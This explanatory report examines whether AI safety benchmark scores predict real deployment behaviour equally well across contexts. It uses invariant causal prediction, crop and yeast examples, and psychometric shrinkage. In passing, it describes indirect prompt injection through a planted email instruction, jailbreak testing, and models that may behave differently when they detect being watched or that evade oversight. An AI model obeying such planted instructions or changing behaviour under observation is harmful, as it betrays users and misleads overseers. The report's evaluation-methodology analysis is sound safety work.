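# Do safety benchmark scores predict deployment behaviour equally well in every context? The invariance test and its limits

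## What a safety benchmark score is used to predict

A safety benchmark is a standard test of how often an artificial intelligence (AI) model does something harmful or unwanted. Most current benchmarks test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A benchmark may check whether a model gives instructions for violence, how it answers a teenager who mentions self-harm, or whether it obeys a malicious order hidden in a web page. Developers, outside auditors and regulators use the results to predict how the model will behave once people use it. Researchers can test whether the results predict behaviour equally well for every kind of use.

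A benchmark gives every model the same set of prompts. A person, a simple program or another AI model marks each response, usually as safe or unsafe. The aggregate score is most often the percentage of responses that passed. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, add two things outside this procedure: the phenomenon the test is meant to measure, such as "harmlessness", and the claim its designers make from the results. Nobody can observe harmlessness directly, so the prompts serve as a proxy for it, and the marks serve as a proxy for the responses.

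### From a prompt to a published number

In September 2026, OpenAI released the model GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a document that describes a model's test results and safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test of indirect prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that the model will read while working for someone else. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the morning's email, and one message contains an instruction to forward the user's contacts to a stranger. The model should write the summary and ignore the instruction.

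GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI built, supplies the attacks. A trial counts as a success if the planted instruction fails to divert the model. OpenAI publishes the average success rate, which rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. The failure rate therefore fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The card's overview then states that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injections than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

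An office worker whose assistant reads email will not necessarily see eighteen times fewer hijacked sessions. That depends on how often attackers try, on the software around the model, and on whether real attackers write the way GPT-Red does. OpenAI also uses GPT-Red to train its models, so the test attacks may resemble Astra's training data more closely than a criminal's attacks would.

The choice of prompts can also bias a comparison between models. The same card includes a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusal training) that attacker models generated to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models refuse less often on this set, which OpenAI says is expected. Some of the gap between old and new models therefore exists because the jailbreaks were written to defeat the old ones.

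The tested system is also not always the one people use. OpenAI ran the jailbreak tests without the safeguards it uses in production, such as classifiers that screen for harmful content. It reported a perfect score for Astra on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn known software flaws into working attacks, but Astra was tested with a special level of access and "not the default production configuration".

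### Scores as forecasts in system cards, audits and rules

OpenAI is careful about some of the forecasts in the Astra card. The main safety prompts are hard conversations from production data in which existing models were not yet giving ideal responses, and OpenAI warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The overview nonetheless describes Astra as significantly safer than Sol in higher-risk scenarios. The two statements are compatible because OpenAI predicts that Astra will do better than Sol in difficult cases without predicting how often Astra will fail. The comparative forecast is more modest, but it still applies a test result to deployment.

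Auditors make similar forecasts from less evidence. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that companies increasingly rely on external evaluations to assess dangerous capabilities before deployment, but that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

Such forecasts now matter for regulation in the European Union. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) describes a voluntary code developed by 13 independent experts. The Commission's page about the code confirms that providers can rely on its safety and security chapter to comply with the Act.

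That chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, asks for model evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the results are accurate within the test setting. External validity means developers can use them as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". A developer may show this, for example, by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real world. None of these examples involves comparing an earlier score with the model's later behaviour, so a developer can offer a careful description of the differences as evidence without having measured how much they matter.

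Other provisions of the code come closer to a check. Evaluators must test a model under conditions that match its expected use, with equivalent tools and an equivalent scaffold (the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools or combines several model calls). Developers must monitor their models after release. They must also add a safety margin to their risk judgements. This margin should cover uncertainties including the "historical accuracy of similar assessments", which could be measured by comparing past scores with past outcomes.

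One clause, which relies more heavily on scores, lets a developer treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, the new model scores no higher on lightweight benchmarks of general capability and of the capabilities relevant to the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different risk scenario and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The developer then need not bring in independent external evaluators. The benchmark condition treats an equal or lower capability score as a sign of equal or lower danger. That inference is reliable only if scores relate to danger in the same way for both models, wherever people use them.

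In the United States, the corresponding guidance is voluntary. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology's playbook also distinguishes kinds of validity and recommends a response when someone uses a system outside the conditions in which its developers validated it.

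### Why predictive validity belongs to a use

Predictive validity is how well a score predicts a stated outcome for a stated use. It differs from construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) places prediction under criterion validity, the correlation between a score and some external criterion. The external criterion is the hard part to obtain because someone has to observe it outside the test.

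The predictive validity of a benchmark score depends on what the score is used to predict. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), following the psychologist Samuel Messick, attaches validity to a particular interpretation and use of results, and warns that evidence for one use does not validate another. For example, a company might use refusal rates on prompts about self-harm to choose the better of two models for a general chatbot, while a school might use the chosen model's rate to estimate how many of its pupils will receive a bad answer in a year. The rates could lead the company to the right choice and still give the school a badly wrong estimate, because pupils write differently from the people who wrote the test, and the school needs an accurate absolute rate, while the company only needs to know which model is better.

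Mukundan and colleagues give an example from hiring. A system may accurately predict how long employees stay in a job. An employer might read a forecast of a short stay as a lack of diligence and reject the applicant, but the forecast's accuracy does not support that inference about diligence.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) therefore recommends that evaluators specify the inference they intend to draw and the conditions under which it holds. A narrow inference is that a model's expected error rate on the benchmark equals the error rate it showed there. A wider inference, such as "This model will behave acceptably in our hospital", requires further assumptions, for instance that performance is robust across related problems and data distributions.

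### The score, the ranking and the predictive relation

Let S be the benchmark score and Y the deployment outcome, meaning the behaviour in real use that the score is meant to predict, such as the number of failures of a given kind per 100,000 conversations. Let e be the environment, one setting from which the data come. Here an environment is usually one deployment context, which is a particular combination of users, tasks, tools, instructions and surrounding software.

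Y should be a rate, because a count would mix a model's behaviour with its popularity. For example, *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on scenarios involving American adolescents. In suicide-attempt scenarios, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 both fell below the "good" standard in 12.5% of cases. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times larger for the OpenAI model, because the researchers had assigned it a platform share of 59%, compared with 3% for the Anthropic model.

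The data points are usually models. Each model contributes one score, and one outcome for each environment where someone has measured it. Some studies instead use pairs of model and failure type, so five models and four failure types yield twenty points. Either way, the samples are small, and models from the same developer are hardly independent of one another.

The predictive relation is the distribution of Y given S within an environment, P(Y | S, e). Analysts often summarise it with a regression line and the scatter around it. Predictive invariance means this distribution is the same in every environment considered. The invented figures below distinguish it from two other kinds of constancy that are easily confused with it. In these figures, S is the percentage of safe responses on the benchmark, run with the instructions and software used in each context, and Y is the number of failures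 per 100,000 conversations.

| Model | Consumer chat: S | Consumer chat: Y | Email agent: S | Email agent: Y | Shop assistant: S | Shop assistant: Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 98 | 20 |
| B | 95 | 50 | 95 | 900 | 95 | 50 |
| C | 99 | 10 | 99 | 820 | 92 | 80 |

In consumer chat, each percentage point below 100 goes with 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. When the same models run in an email agent, their scores stay the same, and C is still the safest and A the least safe, but the relation between score and failures changes. The consumer chat relation forecasts 10 failures for model C, while the email agent produces 820. A buyer can still use the scores to pick the safest of the three models, but one who uses the consumer chat relation to judge whether C is safe enough will underestimate its failures by a factor of 82.

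With the shop assistant, by contrast, the scores and the ranking change but the predictive relation does not. The scores change because the shop's instructions make A more cautious and C less so, but each point below 100 still goes with 10 failures. Anyone who reruns the benchmark under those instructions can use the old line to predict the number of failures. But a developer who published only the consumer-chat scores would have forecast 100 failures for A, which had 20 in the shop. So whether the relation is invariant can depend on whether S comes from a single laboratory run or from a fresh run in each context.

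In a crossed evaluation of five benchmarks, *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) found that safety scores depend on the testing protocol and are not intrinsic properties of a model. The shop assistant example shows that the relation between score and deployment behaviour can hold even when the score changes, and the email agent example shows that it can fail even when the score is stable. The rest of this report is about that relation, which can be tested with a criterion from causal statistics.

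People assume, sometimes without saying so, that benchmark scores relate to deployment behaviour in the same way in every context. Yu and colleagues propose estimating exposure by multiplying a model's failure rate on a benchmark category by the share of real queries that fall into that category. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of a benchmark's self-harm prompts and 95.1% of its prompts on hate and toxicity. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, these categories made up 0.05% and 0.14% of queries. Multiplying gives about 1 and 7 unsafe responses per 100,000 queries, a much wider gap than the refusal rates suggest. The correction is useful, and an analyst can look up a new prevalence for each context. But the failure rate still comes from the benchmark, so the estimate is right only where the model fails on real queries as often as it does on the test's.

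### How much evidence stands behind the forecasts

Two large reviews examined how far benchmark designers support their claims. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences, and 29 experts assessed the 445 language-model benchmarks that remained after screening. They found that 53.4% of the papers presented evidence of construct validity, a generous count because it includes authors who simply argued that their design captured what users want. Only 31.2% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Alignment benchmarks made up just 8.1% of the sample, which excluded tests that companies release without peer review.

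Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks known in advance, 79% rely on pass-or-fail proportions as their main or only measure, and 68% use isolated single-turn exchanges, although people talk to chatbots at length. Few benchmarks attempt to calibrate their scores against real-world outcomes, and the reviewers note that without calibration, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm. They regard their exact counts as indicative, but the percentages are high enough that modest errors in classifying the benchmarks would not change the overall pattern.

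Some outcomes may have no score to calibrate. *Measurement Without Validity* cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions, which found that public benchmarks did not cover capabilities such as self-replication and evading human oversight.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks and found a gap between how useful the tests were meant to be and how useful they were in practice for deployed systems. One cause was uncertainty about how to deal with threats to external validity. Five interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but they suggest that it persists among people who know about it.

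The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce, calls the general problem an evaluation gap. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the report that "benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour", and the work they cite includes studies of fine-tuned and medical models. They add that many benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to measure, and that no test before release can anticipate every way a model might fail.

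However, a score can predict unreliably in two ways, which call for different remedies. First, results may scatter widely around the line in every context. Forecasts are then imprecise, but a developer can measure the scatter once and allow for it with a safety margin. Second, results may stay close to the line within each context, but the line itself may differ between contexts, as it did for the email agent. A developer who had checked the forecast only in consumer chat would have had good data and a close fit, but no warning of the 820 failures.

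## The invariance criterion in causal statistics

For the email agent, the scores stayed the same while the relation between scores and failures changed. Statisticians who study causation have long worked on relations that hold in one setting and break in another. They observed that an outcome's relation to its direct causes often survives a change of setting, while its relation to its side effects often does not. *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2016) turned this observation into a statistical procedure called invariant causal prediction, which compares data from several environments and looks for sets of predictors whose relation to the outcome is the same in all of them.

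Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, traces the claim that causes produce invariant relations back to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The 2016 method works in the other direction, using an invariant relation as evidence about causes.

### A cause, an outcome and a side effect

Suppose that rainfall, X, affects the height of a crop, Y, and that a drone flying over the field produces an estimate of that height, Z. In suitable units, with each variable expressed as a deviation from its average, the system is

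Y = X + noise, and Z = Y + noise.

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and rainfall also has variance 1. To predict height, an analyst can use rainfall, the drone's estimate, both or neither.

A regression of height on rainfall has a slope of 1. For height on the drone's estimate, the slope is the variance of height divided by the variance of the estimate, which is 2/3. It is below 1 because part of any unusually high reading is noise, so the best guess of the height is closer to the average than the reading is.

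Suppose the farm buys a cheaper drone, which raises the noise variance in Z from 1 to 4. Each reading is then a less accurate measure of the true height, and the slope of Y on Z falls to 1/3. In another season, the farm uses the original drone again, but the variance of rainfall is 4. Real differences in height now make up more of the variation in the readings, so the slope rises to 5/6. The slope of height on rainfall is 1 in all three cases. The table gives the slopes for each choice of predictors and, after the semicolon, the variance of Y that the regression leaves unexplained.

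| Predictors | Original setting | Noisier drone | More variable rainfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | no slope; 2 | no slope; 2 | no slope; 5 |
| X | 1; 1 | 1; 1 | 1; 1 |
| Z | 2/3; 2/3 | 1/3; 4/3 | 5/6; 5/6 |
| X and Z | 1/2 and 1/2; 1/2 | 4/5 and 1/5; 4/5 | 1/2 and 1/2; 1/2 |

An analyst who had only the original data and had to choose one predictor would choose the drone, because it leaves less variance unexplained than rainfall does. If the analyst then switched to the cheaper drone but kept the old slope of 2/3, the mean squared error would triple from 2/3 to 2, the same as guessing the average height every time. A forecast from rainfall would still have an error of 1.

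### What the method assumes

The general assumption is that some set of predictors, A*, satisfies

Y = g(predictors in A*, noise)

in every environment, with the same function g and the same noise distribution throughout, and with noise that is independent of the predictors in A*. The predictors themselves may have any distribution and may change freely between environments. An equivalent statement is that the distribution of Y given the predictors in A* is the same in every environment. This is predictive invariance, with a set of predictors in place of a single score.

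Peters and colleagues prove that the direct causes of Y satisfy the assumption if the environments differ only through interventions on other variables. The cheaper drone changed how Z arises, and the wetter and drier spells changed X. Neither changed how rainfall affects height. If the farm also switched to a seed variety that grows 3 units taller for the same rainfall, the relation between rainfall and height would shift, even though rainfall would affect height as before. A test of invariance would then tend to reject the correct answer. The method has to exclude interventions on Y because they alter the mechanism that is supposed to stay constant. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both Y and its predictors.

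It can be hard to tell whether an environment acts on Y. Peters and colleagues looked for causes of completing a bachelor's degree among 4,739 American pupils. They split the pupils into two environments at the median distance from a four-year college, 10 miles, and assumed that distance has no direct influence on who gets a degree. In the discussion printed with the paper, Debopam Bhattacharya and Oliver Linton objected that labour economists usually assume distance does affect college attendance, and that parents who value education may choose where to live accordingly. If they are right, the mechanism that produces the outcome differs between the two groups, and the method's assumption fails.

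Invariance is relative to a particular set of changes. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) gives the example of a person's cognitive mechanisms, which may stay the same on a given day whatever the person looks at, but adapt over longer periods.

### The algorithm and its guarantee

Invariant causal prediction has three steps:

1. Take every subset of the candidate predictors, including the empty set, and test the hypothesis that Y has the same distribution given that subset in every environment.
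2. Keep the subsets for which the test does not reject this hypothesis at a chosen level α, such as 5%.
3. Return the predictors that all the remaining subsets have in common.

Peters and colleagues offer more than one test for the first step. The faster one fits a single regression to the data from all environments and compares the residuals, the gaps between actual and predicted values, between environments. It rejects a subset if the residuals have a different mean or variance in some environment.

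Comparing the unexplained variances can matter more than comparing the regression lines. In *Methods for causal inference from gene perturbation experiments and validation*, Meinshausen, Hauser and colleagues (2016) give an example in which the slope of the outcome on one of its side effects hardly changes between two environments, from 4/9 to 5/12, while the unexplained variance nearly quadruples, from 2/9 to 5/6. An analyst who compared only the slopes could easily mistake this relation for an invariant one.

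If Â is the set that the algorithm returns, the guarantee is

P(Â ⊆ A*) ≥ 1 − α.

With α at 5%, the method returns a predictor outside A* in at most 5% of data sets. A valid test keeps A* with probability at least 1 − α, and when A* is kept, any predictor common to all the remaining subsets must belong to A*. Testing more subsets does not weaken the guarantee, because a false cause can appear in the result only if the test wrongly rejects A*.

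The guarantee limits false discoveries but, as Bühlmann points out, does not cover power, the chance of finding the causes that exist. Even a procedure that always returned the empty set would satisfy it. Peters and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from each of 100 kinds of system. Their method kept the rate of false selections at 5% or below, while every other method's rate reached 40% or more. But it was best at recovering the exact set of causes in only 23 of the 100 systems, compared with 54 for a method that exploits non-normal noise.

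The returned set can also be unreliable for forecasting, because it may be only part of A*, and part of an invariant set need not be invariant. If height depends on rainfall and fertiliser but the algorithm identifies only rainfall, a forecast from rainfall alone can fail when farmers change how much fertiliser they use. A forecaster should therefore look at the subsets that passed the test as well as their intersection. To learn whether a single predictor, such as a benchmark score, has an invariant relation to an outcome, an analyst need only apply the first step to the subset that contains that predictor alone.

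### What each new environment adds

With a single environment, every subset passes because there is no second environment to compare. That includes the empty set, so the passing subsets have no predictor in common and the algorithm returns no predictors. More data from the same environment would not help, since even a million measurements from the original field would be equally consistent with rainfall or the drone's estimate as a cause of height.

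Adding the environment with the noisier drone rules out two of the four subsets in the table, Z alone and X with Z. The empty set remains because the noisier drone does not affect the crop, so the variance of height is still 2. This result is evidence that the drone's estimate is not a cause of height, but the algorithm cannot yet identify rainfall as a cause.

If the analyst compares only the season of variable rainfall with the original setting, the empty set fails because the variance of height rises from 2 to 5. The drone's estimate also fails. Rainfall passes, both alone and combined with the drone's estimate, so the algorithm correctly returns rainfall. With all three environments, only rainfall passes.

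A relation that is the same across five environments is also the same across any four of them. Adding an environment can therefore remove subsets from the list but cannot restore any, so the set of identified causes stays the same or grows. This holds for the true distributions, but a test on a finite sample can err in either direction.

*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that the direct causes always form an invariant set, but usually not the only one. It also proves that they are the unique smallest invariant set only if the environments meet certain conditions. The noisier drone violates those conditions, because the empty set is also invariant and is smaller. With the variable rainfall, X and Z together form a larger invariant set that predicts better than rainfall alone. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, study larger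 invariant sets of this kind, which they call stable blankets.

The method assumes that the mechanism of Y is the same in every environment. Niels Richard Hansen, another contributor to the printed discussion, warned that a single environment that breaks this assumption can change the result completely, even if some subset is close to invariant. The tests may then reject every subset, in which case the method identifies no causes. It also identifies none when so many subsets pass that they have no member in common. An analyst who gets an empty result needs to check which of these happened, because rejection of every subset suggests a broken assumption, while too many passing subsets suggest that the environments are too similar.

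### A test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues tried the method on data that let them check its answers. Biologists had measured the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. The ordinary samples formed one environment and the altered strains the other. To test whether one gene affects another, the researchers held back the strain without the first gene, made their prediction from the remaining data, and then checked the deletion's effect on the second gene. They counted a prediction as correct if the second gene's activity fell in the lowest or highest 1% of its usual range.

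The method predicted eight gene pairs that the researchers could check, and six were correct. Random guesses would be right 9.2% of the time. At most two of each competing method's eight strongest predictions were correct.

In one pair of genes, the activity of YMR321C varied more among the altered strains than in ordinary yeast, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Once the researchers accounted for the second gene, YPL273W, the difference between the two environments was no longer significant.

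The success rate depended on how closely the researchers required models to fit the data. When they accepted a poorer fit, the method named 21 pairs, and only nine were correct. The method also missed almost all of the strong effects. Meinshausen and colleagues reanalysed the data with a stricter definition of a strong effect and counted more than 10,000 among about nine million possible pairs. Seven of the method's 20 most stable predictions were among them, which is far better than chance.

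Yeast is also a favourable case, because the researchers knew which gene each strain lacked and could leave out any strain that lacked the outcome gene itself. The method did worse on a set of 11 signalling proteins, which Qingyuan Zhao and colleagues analysed for the printed discussion. It reported nothing for nine of the proteins and made three discoveries for the other two, but only one of the three discoveries matched a known link. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the linear model was too restrictive. Peters and colleagues replied that some of the experiments may have acted directly on the outcome, and that comparing environments two at a time gives better results.

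### Why passing the test is not proof

A test that fails to reject invariance may have missed a difference. In the study of American pupils, the 13 recorded attributes gave 8,192 possible subsets, and 1,565 of them passed the test. At most one of these can be the true set of direct causes. Most presumably passed because the two groups of pupils were too similar, or the data too noisy, for the test to detect a difference.

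In the crop example, the test's ability to detect a change in slope depends heavily on sample size. With ten fields in each environment, the fall in the drone's slope from 2/3 to 1/3 is only about 1.6 standard errors, and significance at the 5% level requires roughly 2. The analyst would usually find no significant difference, even though the slope had halved. With 100 fields in each environment, the same fall is 5 standard errors and easy to detect. Benchmark studies, which have only a handful of models as data points, are usually closer to the first case.

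Even unlimited data cover only the environments that someone has observed. The statistician Philip Dawid raised this objection in the printed discussion, and a variant of the crop example illustrates it. Suppose rainfall affects crop height only through soil moisture. As long as moisture depends on rainfall in the same way everywhere, rainfall will predict height equally well in every field. Once some farmers install irrigation, this will no longer be true, and the analyst could not have foreseen the change from the earlier data. Dawid concluded that extending an invariance to an entirely new setting requires strong additional assumptions, and he asked what could justify them.

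In reply, Peters and colleagues stated their guarantee more generally. If a set of predictors is invariant across a larger collection of environments that includes the observed ones, then with probability at least 1 − α, that set contains every predictor the algorithm returns. This answers the worry about false causes but helps less with forecasting, because it applies only if such a set exists. If nobody has measured soil moisture and some of the future fields are irrigated, there may be no set of measured predictors that is invariant across the larger collection. Answering Dawid's question about what justifies the extra assumptions requires knowledge of the new setting.

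### A fixed relation can come with changing accuracy

Invariant causal prediction assumes that the distribution of the outcome given its causes is the same in every environment. Descriptions of the method often say instead that a causal model is equally accurate in every environment, and the summary of the 2016 paper encourages this reading with its reference to models that show "invariance in their predictive accuracy across settings and interventions". Kühne and colleagues explain how the two claims differ. If the outcome equals a function of its causes plus independent noise with a fixed distribution, the mean squared error of the causal forecast is the variance of that noise, so it is the same everywhere. Without this additive structure, the error can change whenever the causes take on a different mix of values.

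Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 1% of ordinary questions and 20% of hostile ones, in every context. A forecaster who knows both rates has the correct probability for each answer. Where 90% of questions are ordinary, the mean squared error of these forecasts is about 0.025. Where 90% are hostile, it is about 0.145, nearly six times as large. The relation between type of question and risk of harm is the same in both contexts, but the second contains more of the questions whose outcome is hard to predict. Yes-or-no outcomes, and rates computed from them, generally behave like this because their variance depends on their mean.

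Correlations can mislead in the same way. In the crop example, the correlation between rainfall and height is 0.71 in the original setting and 0.89 when rainfall varies more, even though the slope and the noise are the same in both. A researcher who compared only the correlations would wrongly conclude that the relation had changed.

It is also a mistake to conclude from a constant error that the relation is fixed. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) notes that even when the mean squared error is constant at every value of the forecast, other features of the error distribution can vary. For instance, a forecast might always be off by 1 in one environment, while in another it is exactly right 99% of the time and off by 10 in the remaining 1%. The mean squared error is 1 in both, but only the second environment produces rare, large misses, which may matter most for safety.

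### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant causal prediction needs a list of meaningful predictors, which is hard to supply when the data are images or text. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a way for a machine-learning model to find the invariant features itself. The model learns a summary of its input for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. The proposal also dropped the requirement that the residuals have the same distribution in every environment, since the noise in the outcome may differ between them.

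The idea prompted much follow-up work, some of it critical. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proved that the method can often be expected to do no better than ordinary training, which minimises the average error. The method can even produce a model that relies on non-invariant features and does worse than chance in sufficiently unfamiliar settings. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues showed in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) that the practical version can miss natural invariances in very simple problems, even when given the exact distributions, and that it is extremely sensitive to sampling error. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) describes such failures with infinitely many training environments and proposes a fix.

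Other researchers have kept the explicit list of predictors but changed the statistical method. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) infers which predictors have an invariant relation to the outcome. Its guarantees assume that such a relation exists. If none exists, the method returns the set of predictors that comes closest to being invariant.

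## Why a benchmark score is a symptom and not a cause

In the crop example, rainfall kept its relation to height when the drone changed and when the weather changed, because rain makes crops grow. A benchmark score, by contrast, does not make a model behave well. If an evaluator replaces a strict scorer with a lenient one, the model's score rises, but its users get the same answers as before. The score is like a patient's temperature. An infection raises the temperature and also keeps the patient off work, so a high temperature predicts absence, but cooling the thermometer does not treat the infection.

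### The causal graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each cause to its effect. Let θ stand for a model's dispositions, the unobserved tendencies, such as readiness to refuse or general capability, that affect both its score and its behaviour in use. Arrows run from θ to the benchmark score S and to the deployment outcome Y. The test conditions (the prompts, scorer and settings) also have an arrow to S, and the deployment context has an arrow to Y. No arrow runs from S to Y, because changing the reported score of a finished model doesn't change the model. People can create an indirect link, for instance when a developer trains a model on the benchmark or withholds one that scored badly.

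In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) compare dispositions to the fragility of a glass. A glass is fragile even while unbroken, because it would break if struck hard enough. They write the probability of a behaviour v as p(v | π, θ), where π stands for features of the context and θ for hidden properties of the system. For a capability, the relevant features are the demands of the task, such as the number of digits in a sum. For a propensity, they are incentives, such as a user who would be disappointed by a refusal, or signs that someone is watching. On this account, a score samples the model's behaviour at a few values of π. Voudouris and colleagues add that no mature theory specifies which features matter. Without one, an evaluator cannot easily tell how far a new context differs from the tested ones.

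Invariant causal prediction's guarantee covers direct causes of Y, and S is not one of them. The basic method also assumes that there is no hidden common cause, but θ is one. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (2015), the preprint of Peters and colleagues' paper, extends the method to some systems with hidden variables. But the extension estimates causal coefficients, which give the change in Y if someone altered a predictor and nothing else. That coefficient is correctly zero for a benchmark score, but it doesn't help a forecaster predict Y. A score may still predict behaviour equally well in many contexts, as temperature may predict absence equally well in many offices, but someone has to show this for the changes in question.

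### Evidence for shared dispositions

The graph would be of little use if dispositions were so specific that a model's behaviour on one test had no bearing on its behaviour elsewhere. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran up to 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For the 134 models with complete data, they used factor analysis to look for a few unobserved variables, or factors, that could explain the correlations between scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%.

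Different safety benchmarks pick up common tendencies, but no single quantity called safety determines all their scores. Models' estimated levels on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated negatively, at about −0.7, with levels on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model that refuses more requests of every kind will score higher on the first two benchmarks and lower on the third.

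Correlated scores do not prove a common cause. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), a thesis that extracts capabilities from leaderboard results, acknowledges that its method limits causal interpretation of those capabilities. Voudouris and colleagues object more broadly that latent-variable models infer hidden quantities from patterns of performance without independent evidence of what causes the behaviour.

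In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing a causal link. They used system prompts to push twelve models towards or away from four tendencies, including risk aversion and a habit of answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For most combinations of model and tendency, the correlation between the requested level and the measured level was at least 0.9. A sceptic could reply that a system prompt changes the context but not the disposition.

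They also checked whether such tendencies help predict results on unfamiliar tests. A classifier used ratings of the capabilities each question demands to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Adding ratings of the propensities each question demands improved the predictions on unseen benchmarks for 10 of 12 models. The average gain was 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The result supports a common cause, but the effect is small, and the unseen benchmarks were mostly exam and reasoning questions, which are very different from the harms that safety benchmarks are meant to predict.

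### The same models in a new context

In its simplest form, the graph gives

Y = a + bθ + noise,

where a and b depend on the deployment context. Suppose a company moves a set of models from consumer chat to an email agent. Each model keeps its dispositions and its laboratory score, so a given score reveals as much about θ as it did before. The predictive relation can therefore change only if the new context changes how dispositions produce behaviour, through a, b or the noise.

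Both a and b changed in the invented figures for the email agent. Each point below 100 corresponded to 20 failures instead of 10, and the line implied 800 failures even for a model with a perfect score. Those 800 might come from instructions planted in emails, if the benchmark contained no such attacks. The score would then not measure resistance to planted instructions, a disposition that would hardly matter in chat.

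Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give an example in which one disposition is harmless or harmful depending on the task. A model that slightly prefers red objects must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, the preference makes it choose wrongly. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the same model chooses correctly. An evaluator who had tested only the second case would see no sign of the preference.

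The effect of a model's habit of answering beyond its knowledge also depends on the setting. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) reports that this habit made a difference on tests including TimeQA and MentalQA, in which the supplied passage lacks the answer to one question in two. A model with this habit might do well as an assistant with a complete manual, and badly in an office whose records have gaps. The coefficient b for the habit would be close to zero in the first workplace and large in the second.

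This argument assumes that each model has a single laboratory score. Rerunning the benchmark in every context, as in the shop assistant example, also changes the test conditions, so the relation between score and behaviour can shift even if dispositions produce behaviour exactly as before.

### New models in the same context

Suppose instead that the context stays fixed and a new generation of models replaces the old one. The constants a and b do not change, but the predictive relation still can, because the same score is evidence of a different disposition in a different group of models.

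To see why, take a benchmark that measures a single disposition θ, on a scale where higher values mean safer behaviour:

S = θ + error.

The error averages zero and is unrelated to both θ and the noise in Y. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of mental traits, define the reliability ρ of a score as the variance of θ divided by the variance of S. If ρ is 0.8, true differences between models account for 80% of the variance in scores, and error accounts for the rest.

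An analyst who wants to infer θ from S can regress θ on S. The slope is the covariance of θ and S divided by the variance of S. Since the error is unrelated to θ, that covariance equals the variance of θ, and the slope is ρ. The line passes through the averages of θ and S, which both equal the group mean μ. Hence

E[θ | S] = μ + ρ(S − μ).

This is exact if θ and the error are normally distributed, and otherwise the best straight-line estimate. Truman Kelley published the formula in 1927. It moves each score towards the average of its group, and moves it further when the test is less reliable. Substituting it into the equation for Y gives

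E[Y | S] = a + b[μ + ρ(S − μ)].

The forecast depends on μ, so two models with the same score in the same context can have different expected outcomes if they come from different groups.

Suppose older models have a mean score of 50 and newer ones a mean of 60, with a reliability of 0.8 in both groups. One model from each group scores 55. The estimate of θ is 50 + 0.8 × 5 = 54 for the older model and 60 − 0.8 × 5 = 56 for the newer one. Each estimate is closer to the group's mean than the score is, because the older model was probably a little lucky to score above its group's mean and the newer one a little unlucky to score below its own.

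If the failure rate per 100,000 conversations is 1,000 − 10θ plus noise, the expected rates are 460 for the older model and 440 for the newer one. A developer who had fitted the line to older models would forecast 460 failures for the newer model, which is 20 too many. At every score, the error is b(1 − ρ) times the difference between the group means. The forecast is too cautious here because the newer models are safer on average. If their mean were 40, the forecast would be 20 failures too low. With a reliability of 0.5, the errors would be 50 failures instead of 20.

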